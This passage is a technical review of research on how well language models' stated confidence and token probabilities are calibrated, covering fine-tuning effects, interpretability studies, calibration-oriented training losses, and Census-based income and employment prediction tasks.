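Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama the error fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including this one. For Mistral-7B, the error rose slightly in most of the tests with direct answers. The Llama result contradicts their claim less than it seems to. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, Llama's average confidence rose from about 0.93 to 0.94 with ordinary PPO, and the error fell because accuracy rose by more.

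The third row is better evidence for the effect of the biased rewards, because it is the only row where they acted directly on stated confidence. Adding accuracy and calibration error, as before, gives an average stated confidence of 0.997. On a set of school mathematics problems, this version solved 10.5% when it answered without writing out its working, and its calibration error was 0.895. These two figures add up to 1.000 and AUROC was exactly 0.5, so the model must have given essentially every answer the highest rating.

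Both remedies lowered the error without improving the ranking, and AUROC stayed below 0.6 on this test. PPO-C also doesn't reward a model for stating the true frequency. Its correction is proportional to s − 0.5, so for an answer that is likely to beat the average, stating 1 always gives a higher expected reward than stating 0.7. To train a model to state accurate numbers, the reward needs to work like a proper scoring rule.

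The supervised model in the first row already had an average stated score of about 0.93 with an accuracy of 72%, so preference fine-tuning isn't the only source of high stated scores. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) suggest that another source is the training text, in which people often use numbers figuratively and exaggerate their confidence.

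### Exact probabilities against stated numbers

Bentegeac and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated confidence, which had not been possible with the closed chatbots of 2023. They selected nine chatbots that provide token probabilities and gave them 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each reply contained an answer letter and a stated confidence from 0 to 100. The token score was the probability of the letter, without renormalization.

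The stated scores hardly varied. Each model's median was between 90 and 100, mostly in multiples of 5, whether or not the answer was right. The token score ranked answers better in all nine models:

| Chatbot | AUROC, stated score | AUROC, token score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |

The token score also had the lower Brier score in every model, though for GPT-4o the difference was small (0.09 against 0.10). But some of the larger models had a lower calibration error with the stated score. The token score was also less useful where a model had less knowledge. On questions from mainland China, its AUROC for Phi-3-Mini was only 0.56.

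Tian and colleagues' strongest results concern calibration error, while those of Bentegeac and colleagues concern ranking, which helps explain why the two studies seem to conflict. How token probabilities are measured also matters. After preference fine-tuning, much of the useful information lies in small differences between high probabilities, such as 0.99 and 0.9999. Exact probabilities show these differences, but ten sampled replies usually don't, because both answers would usually appear ten times out of ten. For GPT-4, the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers rounds to 100%. Above it, 94% of the answers were correct, compared with 57% below it.

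Neither score works well on every kind of question. The model that Matta and colleagues found near-certain of incompatible answers was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. On the same hard factual questions, its stated score had a calibration error of 0.778 and an AUROC of 0.559, and its token score had an error of 0.700 and an AUROC of 0.596. Calibration error here is the square root of the average squared gap, so these figures are not comparable with those above. Agreement among 16 sampled answers did far better, with an error of 0.251 and an AUROC of 0.825. The same kind of score did worse than stated confidence in 2023, so its rank also depends on the model and the questions.

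Stated scores can be rescaled like token scores if labelled examples are available. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) used 1,000 labelled examples to correct the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano in text classification. When GPT-5-mini judged how much control a text's emotion conveys, its calibration error was 0.624. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.351, because it can move scores towards 0.5 but not past it. Platt scaling, which can also shift all the scores up or down, reduced it to 0.005. On a humour dataset, Platt scaling reduced GPT-5-mini's calibration error from 0.329 to 0.031, but its Brier score was still 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get.

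## What a model's stated confidence is computed from

The same network produces both scores, so a stated score might only restate the token probabilities, in which case asking for it would add no information. If the model instead evaluates its answer separately, the two scores could be wrong in different ways. Researchers have tested these two possibilities by changing a model's internal activity and measuring how the number it writes changes.

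A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, called its activation. A mechanism called attention lets each token's activation depend on those of earlier tokens, but not later ones.

### When the confidence is formed

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied Google's Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. The model first answered TriviaQA questions. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt, followed by a line break, a list of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon. The model wrote its confidence level after the colon. These stated levels had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

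The line break comes after the answer but before any mention of a rating. If the model worked out its confidence only on request, the activation there would not yet contain it. To test this, the researchers averaged the activations for the 25 answers with the highest ratings and for the 25 with the lowest, then added the difference between the two averages to the activation at one position in one layer. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Changing the activation at the token right after the line break had no effect.

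Next, they replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in a single layer, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token instead recovered none. When they moved the line break's activation from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. An activation from another high-confidence question did not have this effect, so the line break carries information specific to confidence.

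The researchers also blocked attention between tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changed 21% of the ratings. Blocking it from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10%, the same as in a control test. The model therefore seems to form its confidence just after the answer and retrieve it when it writes the rating.

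Information also reaches the rating by routes other than the line break. With the longer prompt, blocking all later tokens from attending to the line break changed 20% of the ratings, while blocking all attention to the answer's last token changed 50%. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, replacing the line break's activation with an average had no effect, probably because the written reasoning carried the same information. The restoration result did hold for Magistral, for Qwen 2.5 7B, and for Gemma on mathematics and exam questions.

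### How much comes from token probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues also tested how well the answer's token probabilities predict the stated confidence. Six summaries of the log probabilities, including the average, the lowest value and the value for the first token, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activation at the line break explained a further 38%. Changing the activation just before the answer, which determines the first answer token, had no effect on the stated confidence. The stated confidence is therefore not a simple readout of how probable the answer's words were.

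The stated score was slightly worse than the average log-probability at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared to 0.75. The additional 38% includes anything that affects the rating, whether or not it relates to correctness. The ratings also varied with the prompt, with a correlation of only 0.63 between the model's ratings of the same questions in two different prompts.

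The comparison also leaves out the kind of token score that developers use for risk. The six summaries describe the probability of the answer's wording, which Lin and colleagues had already criticized as a measure of confidence. A score such as P(True) or P(unsafe) is the probability of a label that the model would write when asked about the answer. That label would appear in the same place as a stated number, so the score could draw on the same stored evaluation.

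### Components that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make its stated confidence too high. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and three sets of factual questions (PopQA, NQOpen and MMLU). Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For every wrong answer, they made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have given the correct answer. They measured confidence as the average logit of six high numbers minus that of six low ones, and selected the cases in which this difference was sharply lower in the second version.

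Comparing the two versions of each conversation showed that the difference came from a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Many of the ten most important components in each model were the same for all three datasets. Removing the 3,000 strongest connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the measured preference for high numbers.

These components do not seem to detect whether an answer is correct. In a control experiment on PopQA, Qwen started with high confidence in its own wrong answer. Replacing that answer with the correct one lowered the confidence measure by 8.50. A different wrong answer of the same type lowered it by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase of similar length lowered it by 8.68. The researchers had selected cases where confidence fell, so the control doesn't show how often this happens across all answers.

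This result partly conflicts with the idea that stated confidence is an evaluation of answer quality. Both could be right if the model stores a rough evaluation and other components then raise the stated number regardless of correctness. The two studies used models of very different sizes, and neither tested this combined explanation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that preference fine-tuning may strengthen the upward bias, which would fit reward models' tendency to score high stated confidence more favorably, but they didn't compare models before and after that training.

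Weakening the components' effect made the stated scores much better calibrated. The table compares this with Platt scaling of the finished scores. The researchers fitted Platt scaling on half of the labelled answers and tested it on the other half. They chose the steering strength shown here after trying several on the full dataset, so the comparison favours steering.

| Model and questions | Original ECE | After steering | After Platt scaling |
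|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Platt scaling had the lower error in all four cases and doesn't require access to the model's internals. Steering can also remove useful information. For Llama on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The scores became better calibrated on average but apparently worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

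### What the answer logits represent

The token score raises a similar question. A large gap between the logits of two answers might reflect the strength of the evidence, or only a preference that happens to go along with being right. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, tested this with methods from research on animal decisions. Their measure was the logit difference d between two answers, which fully determines the renormalized token score:

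P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−d).

In the simplest tasks, a model looked at an image and judged contrast, size or shape. The researchers controlled how easy each judgment was and varied irrelevant details, such as the exact position of objects. If d measures noisy evidence, a larger gap should mean a better chance of being right, even among equally easy images. The gap should also grow with easiness when the model is right and shrink with easiness when it is wrong. This is because the evidence on an easy image usually points strongly to the right answer, so an error occurs only when noise pushes the evidence slightly past the midpoint.

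Qwen 2.5 7B showed both patterns in all three image tasks. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemini Flash 3 mostly did too, although the gap stayed flat for Gemma 3's errors on contrast. The patterns also appeared when Qwen and Gemma 3 judged which of two cities had more people, a task that depends on memory. When the models had to count or find objects in blurred pictures, larger gaps still predicted correct answers, but the gaps for errors did not shrink as the images got clearer. The researchers can't tell whether the theory fails there or whether blur is a poor measure of the evidence available to the model.

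In a follow-up on the contrast task, the model was told to withhold its answer unless the answer had at least a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, mostly those with small logit gaps, and 99.95% of the rest were correct. The researchers call this near-optimal because the model kept almost the same answers as a rule based on the logit gap would have kept. The signal ranked the answers well, but the model was far too cautious in applying the 60% threshold, since 91.2% of the answers it withheld were also correct.

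All three studies concern a model's confidence in its own answers, and none asked a model to rate how harmful something is. A monitor that reads a proposed command might also evaluate it before anyone asks for a rating, and similar components might raise or lower its risk score, but that is an inference from these results. The direction of that effect is especially uncertain, because high confidence that an action is safe means a low risk score.

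### A loss that rewards accurate numbers

A model's internal activations can contain more information about whether its answer is correct than the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on Gemma 3 4B's activations identified correct answers with an AUROC of up to 0.837, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence. Training might make the stated confidence reflect some of this information.

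Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, designed a loss for this purpose, the tokenized Brier score. At the point where the model is about to write its confidence, they read the probability q_i of each number i on a scale from 0 to N and renormalize these probabilities. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

sum over i of q_i × (y − i/N)².

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it sampled its number from those probabilities. Training requires only a label for whether each answer was right, so nobody has to decide what the correct confidence would have been.

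To see why the loss favours accurate numbers, suppose that answers of a certain kind are correct with probability η. If the model always states p for them, the average loss is

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η).

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the loss is lowest when p is as close to η as the scale allows. With η = 0.70, the expected loss is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 90%. It is 0.22 for choosing between 60% and 80% at random, so training also pushes the model to put all its probability on a single number. The loss is therefore a proper scoring rule for stated numbers, unlike the PPO-C reward in the previous section.

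The researchers trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

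The results depended on the model and the questions. On HotpotQA itself, Llama's error fell from 0.480 to 0.041, but Qwen's fell only from 0.631 to 0.421. A proper scoring rule determines which confidence values would score best, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce them. When the researchers trained Llama on mathematics problems instead, its error on HotpotQA was 0.231. Accuracy also fell slightly in most tests, for example from 36.2% to 33.2% for Llama on HotpotQA.

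Li and colleagues report that ConfTuner outperforms the token score P(True). For Llama, the average calibration error was 0.108 with ConfTuner and 0.343 with P(True). But they trained only ConfTuner's stated score. The two methods also ranked answers about equally well, with an average AUROC of 0.674 for ConfTuner and 0.669 for P(True). On TriviaQA, P(True) ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.775 against ConfTuner's 0.682. The experiment shows the benefit of training on labelled answers more clearly than any advantage of stated scores over token scores.

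A model can be trained to rate answers that another model gave. After training on GPT-4o's answers, Llama rated them with an average calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings, and a slightly higher AUROC (0.628 against 0.595). GPT-4o therefore had no clear advantage in judging its own answers, which is encouraging for monitors that must rate another model's work.

### Numbers that the model rarely tries

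*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines why reinforcement learning with a good reward may still leave a reasoning model's stated confidence too high. Before this training, three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. The researchers call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

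One existing method, RLCR, gives a reward of z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and c is the stated confidence. The second part is a Brier score, so the reward favours accurate numbers. But the model learns only from numbers it actually writes. In the paper's simplified analysis, the training signal for a number i is

π_i × (u_i − J),

where π_i is the probability of writing it, u_i is its average reward, and J is the average reward over all the numbers the model might write.

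Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly 30% of the time and states its confidence as either 0.95 or 0.30. If it writes 0.30 half the time, the training signal in favour of 0.30 is 0.106. If it writes 0.30 only 1% of the time, the signal is 0.004, about 25 times weaker, even though 0.30 is just as accurate. A model can therefore keep using a few high numbers for a long time during training. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

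The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's correctness, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the targets are 0.80 for the right answers and 0.30 for the wrong ones, and the average target equals the success rate, 0.60. CalibSFT then selects equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model trains on the whole confidence scale. The model learns to state confidence from all the selected examples, but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

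The table gives Qwen3-8B's results on eight mathematics tests, followed by those on eight tests of other kinds.

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.344 / 0.469 | 0.719 / 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 / 0.255 | 0.799 / 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 / 0.312 | 0.824 / 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 / 0.182 | 0.863 / 0.713 |

RLCR alone improved both measures considerably, so a concentrated prior slows learning but doesn't prevent it. On both groups of tests, adding CalibSFT lowered the average calibration error and raised AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tested. But the error outside mathematics stayed between 0.17 and 0.19, about twice the best result in mathematics, so a developer who trains a model to state accurate confidence in one field still has to check it in another.

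### When the training examples all say 95%

Supervised training fails if too few of the confidence targets are low. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and set the target confidence by how many answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. This filter removed nearly all the low targets. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

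Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 of a score based on the spread of the first token's probabilities. Training on the same targets shuffled at random among the questions gave an AUROC of only 0.501, so the model had learned more than a format. But it now almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%. Of the answers it rated 5%, 22.3% were correct, and of those it rated 95%, 77.1% were. The training had taught the model to sort answers into two groups, but the confidence it stated for each was off by about 17 or 18 percentage points. Accuracy was still low, at 49.7%.

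Cacioli calls the ten-answer score "self-consistency" and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for it. But the score counts correct answers, so computing it requires an answer key. It can supply training targets for questions with known answers, but it doesn't show how well agreement among answers would work when the correct answer is unknown.

### Training a model to judge other text

Rating risk usually means judging text that someone else wrote. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment, which trained models to state the probability that people would prefer one of two replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash voted in place of people, playing randomly chosen characters. The training reward was 1 minus the Brier score, and the test compared each stated probability with ten votes. The token score came from the probabilities of "A" and "B".

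| Score | Gemma-2-9B, ECE | Gemma-2-9B, Brier | Qwen-2.5-7B, ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, untrained | 0.118 | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.228 |
| Token, untrained | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.210 | 0.213 |
| Token, fitted temperature | 0.083 | 0.122 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| Stated, after training | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.110 |

Before training, the stated score had the lower calibration error and the token score had the lower Brier score in both models. After training, the stated score had the best Brier score, but for Gemma, the token score with a single fitted temperature had a slightly lower calibration error. The researchers did not train the token score in the same way, so the table can't show which score would be better if both were fully trained. The trained scores predict how Gemini's characters would vote, so they are calibrated to simulated opinions, not real outcomes.

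## Predicting income from Census records

Cruz and colleagues tested both scores on records from the American Community Survey, a yearly Census Bureau questionnaire. Their main task was to predict whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model gets ten facts about the person: age, type of employer, schooling, marital status, occupation, birthplace, place in the household, weekly working hours, sex and race. These facts are not enough to determine the answer with certainty.

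### What a quiz can hide

The better a model does on a quiz, the harder it is to see whether fine-tuning has distorted its scores. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for reward training, that fine-tuning turns every score of 0.60 into 0.92 and every score of 0.98 into almost 1. This adds only about 0.02 to the calibration error on quiz questions that the model gets right 98% of the time, but about 0.32 on a task where the real frequency is often near 0.60.

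Overconfidence does show up on a quiz that is hard for the model, but it could have two causes. The model may estimate its own knowledge poorly, or it may no longer produce middling scores at all. The income task separates these causes because it requires many middling scores regardless of the model's knowledge. Calibration error can differ greatly between quizzes and prediction tasks. One model in *MedJev* (2026) had a calibration error between 0.028 and 0.063 on three sets of medical questions, but 0.286 when it predicted deaths in hospital.

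### From a survey row to two scores

The researchers' software, folktexts, turns each row of the survey table into a prompt. The prompt first states that the data describe a respondent to a 2018 survey of US residents, because a score calibrated for one population may be wrong for another. It then lists the facts in plain words, one per line, and ends with one of two questions. For the token score, the question asks for the person's total income over the past 12 months and offers "Below $50,000" and "Above $50,000" as options A and B. For the stated score, it asks for the probability that the income is above $50,000.

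Averaging the token score over both orders of the options can make a bias toward option A look like uncertainty about the person. A model that puts 0.95 on option A whatever the option contains would score 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other, for an average of 0.50. For the stated score, the software writes the opening "0." itself, so every model returns a usable figure, even if it would otherwise have refused.

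Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models with 2 billion to 141 billion parameters. Sixteen were the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and Gemma families. The other was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version. The published version of the paper adds GPT-4o for the income task. The models scored 160,000 people without seeing any solved examples. For comparison, the researchers trained two conventional statistical models, logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), on 1.5 million other records.

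### Better calibration, slightly worse ranking

The table gives results for five instruction-tuned models, with the token score first and the stated score second.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 / 0.05 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.24 / 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.19 / 0.16 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.22 / 0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.27 / 0.23 |
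| Yi 34B | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.19 / 0.21 |

Among the ten tuned models, including GPT-4o, the stated score had the lower calibration error in all but Yi 34B. The token score ranked people better in all but Mistral 7B, where the two scores ranked them equally well. Cruz and colleagues suggest that stated scores rank worse because the models output only a few different numbers, so many people get the same score.

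In this population, 37% of people earned more than $50,000, so giving everyone a score of 0.37 would produce a Brier score of 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23. GPT-4o mini's token scores ranked people well, but their Brier score was slightly worse than that. A user who took them as probabilities would have done better to use the average for everyone. Although the model had no training on the survey, its stated scores had a Brier score of 0.16, which was better than the logistic regression's (0.18) and fairly close to XGBoost's (0.13).

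Llama 3 70B gained much less from stating a number, and its stated scores did only as well as the constant. Yi 34B got worse in every respect when it stated a number. When the researchers treated every score over 0.5 as a prediction of "above $50,000", Yi's accuracy was 72% with the token score and 48% with the stated one.

### Scores in the middle and scores at the ends

Before instruction tuning, the token scores formed a narrow hump, which Cruz and colleagues describe as centred around 0.5. After tuning, many scores were near 0 or 1. To measure over- or underconfidence, the researchers subtracted accuracy from the average confidence in the predicted label. For Llama 3 70B, the difference was −0.07 before tuning (underconfident) and +0.22 after (overconfident). Accuracy was 70% before and 69% after, so average confidence must have risen from about 0.63 to 0.91. Tuning did not make the model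 better at the task, as AUROC was also unchanged at 0.86.

Cruz and colleagues varied the real uncertainty by giving Mixtral 8x7B two facts about each person and then adding two more at a time. They report the spread of the token scores as a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.

| Facts in the prompt | Base: AUROC | ECE | Spread | Tuned: AUROC | ECE | Spread |
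|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace, race | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| + household, employer | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| + marital status, sex | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| + age, schooling | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| + occupation, hours | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Birthplace and race reveal little about income, so a calibrated model should give almost everyone a score near 0.37. The base model did this, with scores that averaged 0.37 and hardly varied. The tuned model's scores averaged 0.15 and varied far more, although it ranked people only slightly better.

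With all ten facts, the base and tuned versions of Mixtral had nearly the same calibration error, but the base model's scores were spread much too narrowly (a standard deviation of 0.06) and the tuned model's too widely (0.41). XGBoost was almost perfectly calibrated, so its spread gives a rough reference. For a perfectly calibrated score, the Brier score equals the variance of the outcome minus the variance of the scores, so XGBoost's scores had a variance of about 0.23 − 0.13 = 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. Mixtral ranked people less well than XGBoost, so its ideal spread would be somewhat smaller. As the base model got more facts, it ranked people better but its scores barely spread out, which is why its calibration got worse.

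The instruction-tuned model's scores were spread too widely with both two facts and ten, but the spread did shrink when the model had fewer facts. Cruz and colleagues' conclusion that instruction tuning polarizes scores regardless of the real uncertainty is therefore a little too strong.

The claim that base models consistently overestimate uncertainty has exceptions. The base versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B correctly predicted whether income was above $50,000 for only 38% and 37% of people, respectively. With two options, confidence in the predicted label is at least 0.5, so both models were overconfident by at least 0.12 on average. They ranked people by their likelihood of earning more than $50,000 fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.76, but most of their scores were on the wrong side of 0.5.

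With stated scores, by contrast, the base models were more overconfident than the tuned models, whose average confidence was close to their accuracy. For example, tuning lowered the calibration error of Mistral 7B's stated scores from 0.36 to 0.16, while the error of its token scores stayed at about 0.20. But tuning improved stated scores less consistently than it worsened token scores. Across the eight pairs of models and all five Census tasks, tuning raised the token score's calibration error in 29 of 40 comparisons and lowered the stated score's in 25. On income alone, it lowered the stated score's error in only four of the eight pairs.

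### Four other Census questions

The other tasks are to predict whether a person has a job, moved in the past year, commutes for more than 20 minutes, or has public health insurance. The first two columns of figures show how many of the nine tuned models did better with the stated score. The last two columns show Mixtral 8x22B's results, with the token score first.

| Task | Lower ECE | Higher AUROC | Mixtral: ECE | Mixtral: AUROC |
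|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.85 / 0.84 |
| Employment | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0.38 / 0.06 | 0.60 / 0.87 |
| Moved house | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
| Commute | 9 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0.31 / 0.12 | 0.66 / 0.64 |
| Public insurance | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.70 / 0.71 |

The stated score had the lower calibration error in 38 of the 45 comparisons and tied in one. Four of the six exceptions came from Yi 34B and two from Llama 3 8B. The loss in ranking was less consistent. Cruz and colleagues describe it as a small but consistent drop on four of the five tasks, but on public insurance the stated score ranked people better for most of the tuned models.

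Mixtral's employment result shows that a model can have predictive information that its token scores don't reflect. The base model's token scores had an AUROC of 0.86 on this task. After tuning, their AUROC dropped to 0.60, but the tuned model's stated scores reached 0.87. Tuning had made the probabilities of A and B less informative, but the model could still distinguish people who were likely to have a job.

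On the question about moving house, good calibration meant very little. Mixtral's stated scores had a calibration error of 0.05, but their AUROC of 0.54 was close to guessing, and their Brier score of 0.20 was no better than a constant score's. Gemma 2B had an even lower calibration error, 0.02, with an AUROC of 0.50. In effect, both models gave everyone the average rate of moving. The facts did contain useful information, since XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.74.

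A model that did well on one question could do badly on another. GPT-4o mini's stated scores had an error of 0.05 on income, 0.23 on employment and 0.22 on moving house. For every task, at least one language model was well calibrated, but not always the same one, so a developer would need some labelled records to choose a model.

### Errors that differ between groups

The tuned Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people an average of 0.17 lower than Asian people with the same real chance of a high income. For Yi 34B, the difference was 0.13. These were the largest differences, and most models showed much smaller ones. A lender that used such scores would in effect hold Black applicants to a higher standard than Asian applicants.

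The width of the score distribution may explain part of this. Suppose 25% of one group and 50% of another earn more than $50,000, and a model gives everyone a score of about 0.40. The scores are too high by 0.15 for the first group and too low by 0.10 for the second. A polarized model tends to make the opposite error, because it pushes low scores down and high scores up. Consistent with this, base models' token scores favoured Black people relative to White people on average, and tuned models' scores disadvantaged them, except for the two tuned Gemma models, which predicted a high income for everyone.

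This could happen even if the models did not rely on race directly. When the researchers shuffled one fact at a time among the records, shuffling race reduced AUROC the least. Removing race from the prompt might therefore leave much of the difference in place.

### What else changed between the versions

Instruction-tuned models have usually had both supervised training and preference fine-tuning, so the Census comparison can't show which of them polarized the scores. Preference fine-tuning is a plausible cause, because it rewards always choosing the more likely label, but supervised training can have a similar effect. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the base model Pythia-7B with Dolly-v2-7B, a version of Pythia trained on instructions and answers. On questions about cause and effect, the calibration error was 0.13 for Pythia and 0.36 for Dolly.

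*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also found that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on exam questions, whichever instruction dataset the developers used. It argues that calibration on the training examples doesn't carry over to the test questions because the two differ. In the earlier comparison of three Mistral-7B versions, however, the supervised version was better calibrated than the DPO version. How much supervised training harms calibration seems to depend on the model and the data.

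The prompt's format also affects calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions, with and without the chat template, the special markers that separate a user's text from the model's reply. Tuning caused about five-sixths of the total rise in calibration error, and the template caused the rest. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), however, tuning did not change calibration in a consistent direction, even though tuned models were generally more certain of their answers than base models.

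The two scores are also hard to compare because their prompts ask different questions. The multiple-choice prompt asks for a fact, the person's income, while the other asks for a probability. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking about a probability rather than from having the model write a number. One could test this by offering ranges of probability as lettered options and reading the token probabilities of the letters.

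Cruz and colleagues also used a single wording for each score. *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, which covers 50 models and six prediction tasks, found that changing the prompt varied a single model's predictions somewhat. The current documentation of the *folktexts package* lists options that the 2024 experiments lacked, including a chat template and a mode in which the model reasons in writing before it states a probability. It gives no results for these options, so the Census figures describe scores that models produced without first reasoning in writing.

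### A test on 31 datasets

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, used folktexts to compute token scores for four tuned models on 31 datasets, with up to 1,000 records from each. The datasets included the five Census tasks, and the others covered subjects such as flight delays, taxi trips, spam and credit risk. On income, GPT-4o mini had a calibration error of 0.19 and GPT-4o had 0.17, close to the 0.24 and 0.18 that Cruz and colleagues had found. Across all the datasets, the median error was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama-3.1-8B.

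An overconfident model gives scores that are too low for unlikely outcomes and too high for likely ones. On many tasks, however, Ren and colleagues found that nearly all the scores were too high, or nearly all were too low. For example, a model might give scores of 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85 for three groups whose real frequencies are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models can often identify which facts matter but misestimate how common the outcome is, and that this contradicts the earlier account of overconfidence.

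The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the measure Cruz and colleagues used, confidence minus accuracy, can't distinguish polarization from scores that are too high overall. The tuned Gemma 7B gave almost everyone a token score near 1 on the income task. By this measure it was extremely overconfident, but its AUROC was 0.84, so its error was mostly in the overall level of its scores. The distinction matters when choosing a correction because Platt scaling, unlike temperature scaling, can fix a wrong overall level.

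Ranking ability was a poor guide to calibration. GPT-4o mini had an AUROC of 0.89 both for predicting long taxi rides in Mexico City and for predicting employment, but its calibration error was 0.05 on the first task and 0.42 on the second. A model that did well on one question also did not necessarily do well on another question about the same records. Ren and colleagues created 285 more tasks by having the models predict other columns of the same tables. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in AUROC, and the rest was variation between tasks from the same dataset.

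Across all 316 tasks, the models tended to rank cases better when their token scores varied more. GPT-4o mini's average AUROC was 0.72 overall and 0.84 on the tasks where its scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4. A developer without labelled records could use the spread of scores as a first check, since near-identical scores for everyone suggest that the model can't tell the cases apart. Widely spread scores can still be poorly calibrated. Mixtral's income scores, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.41 and a calibration error of 0.16.

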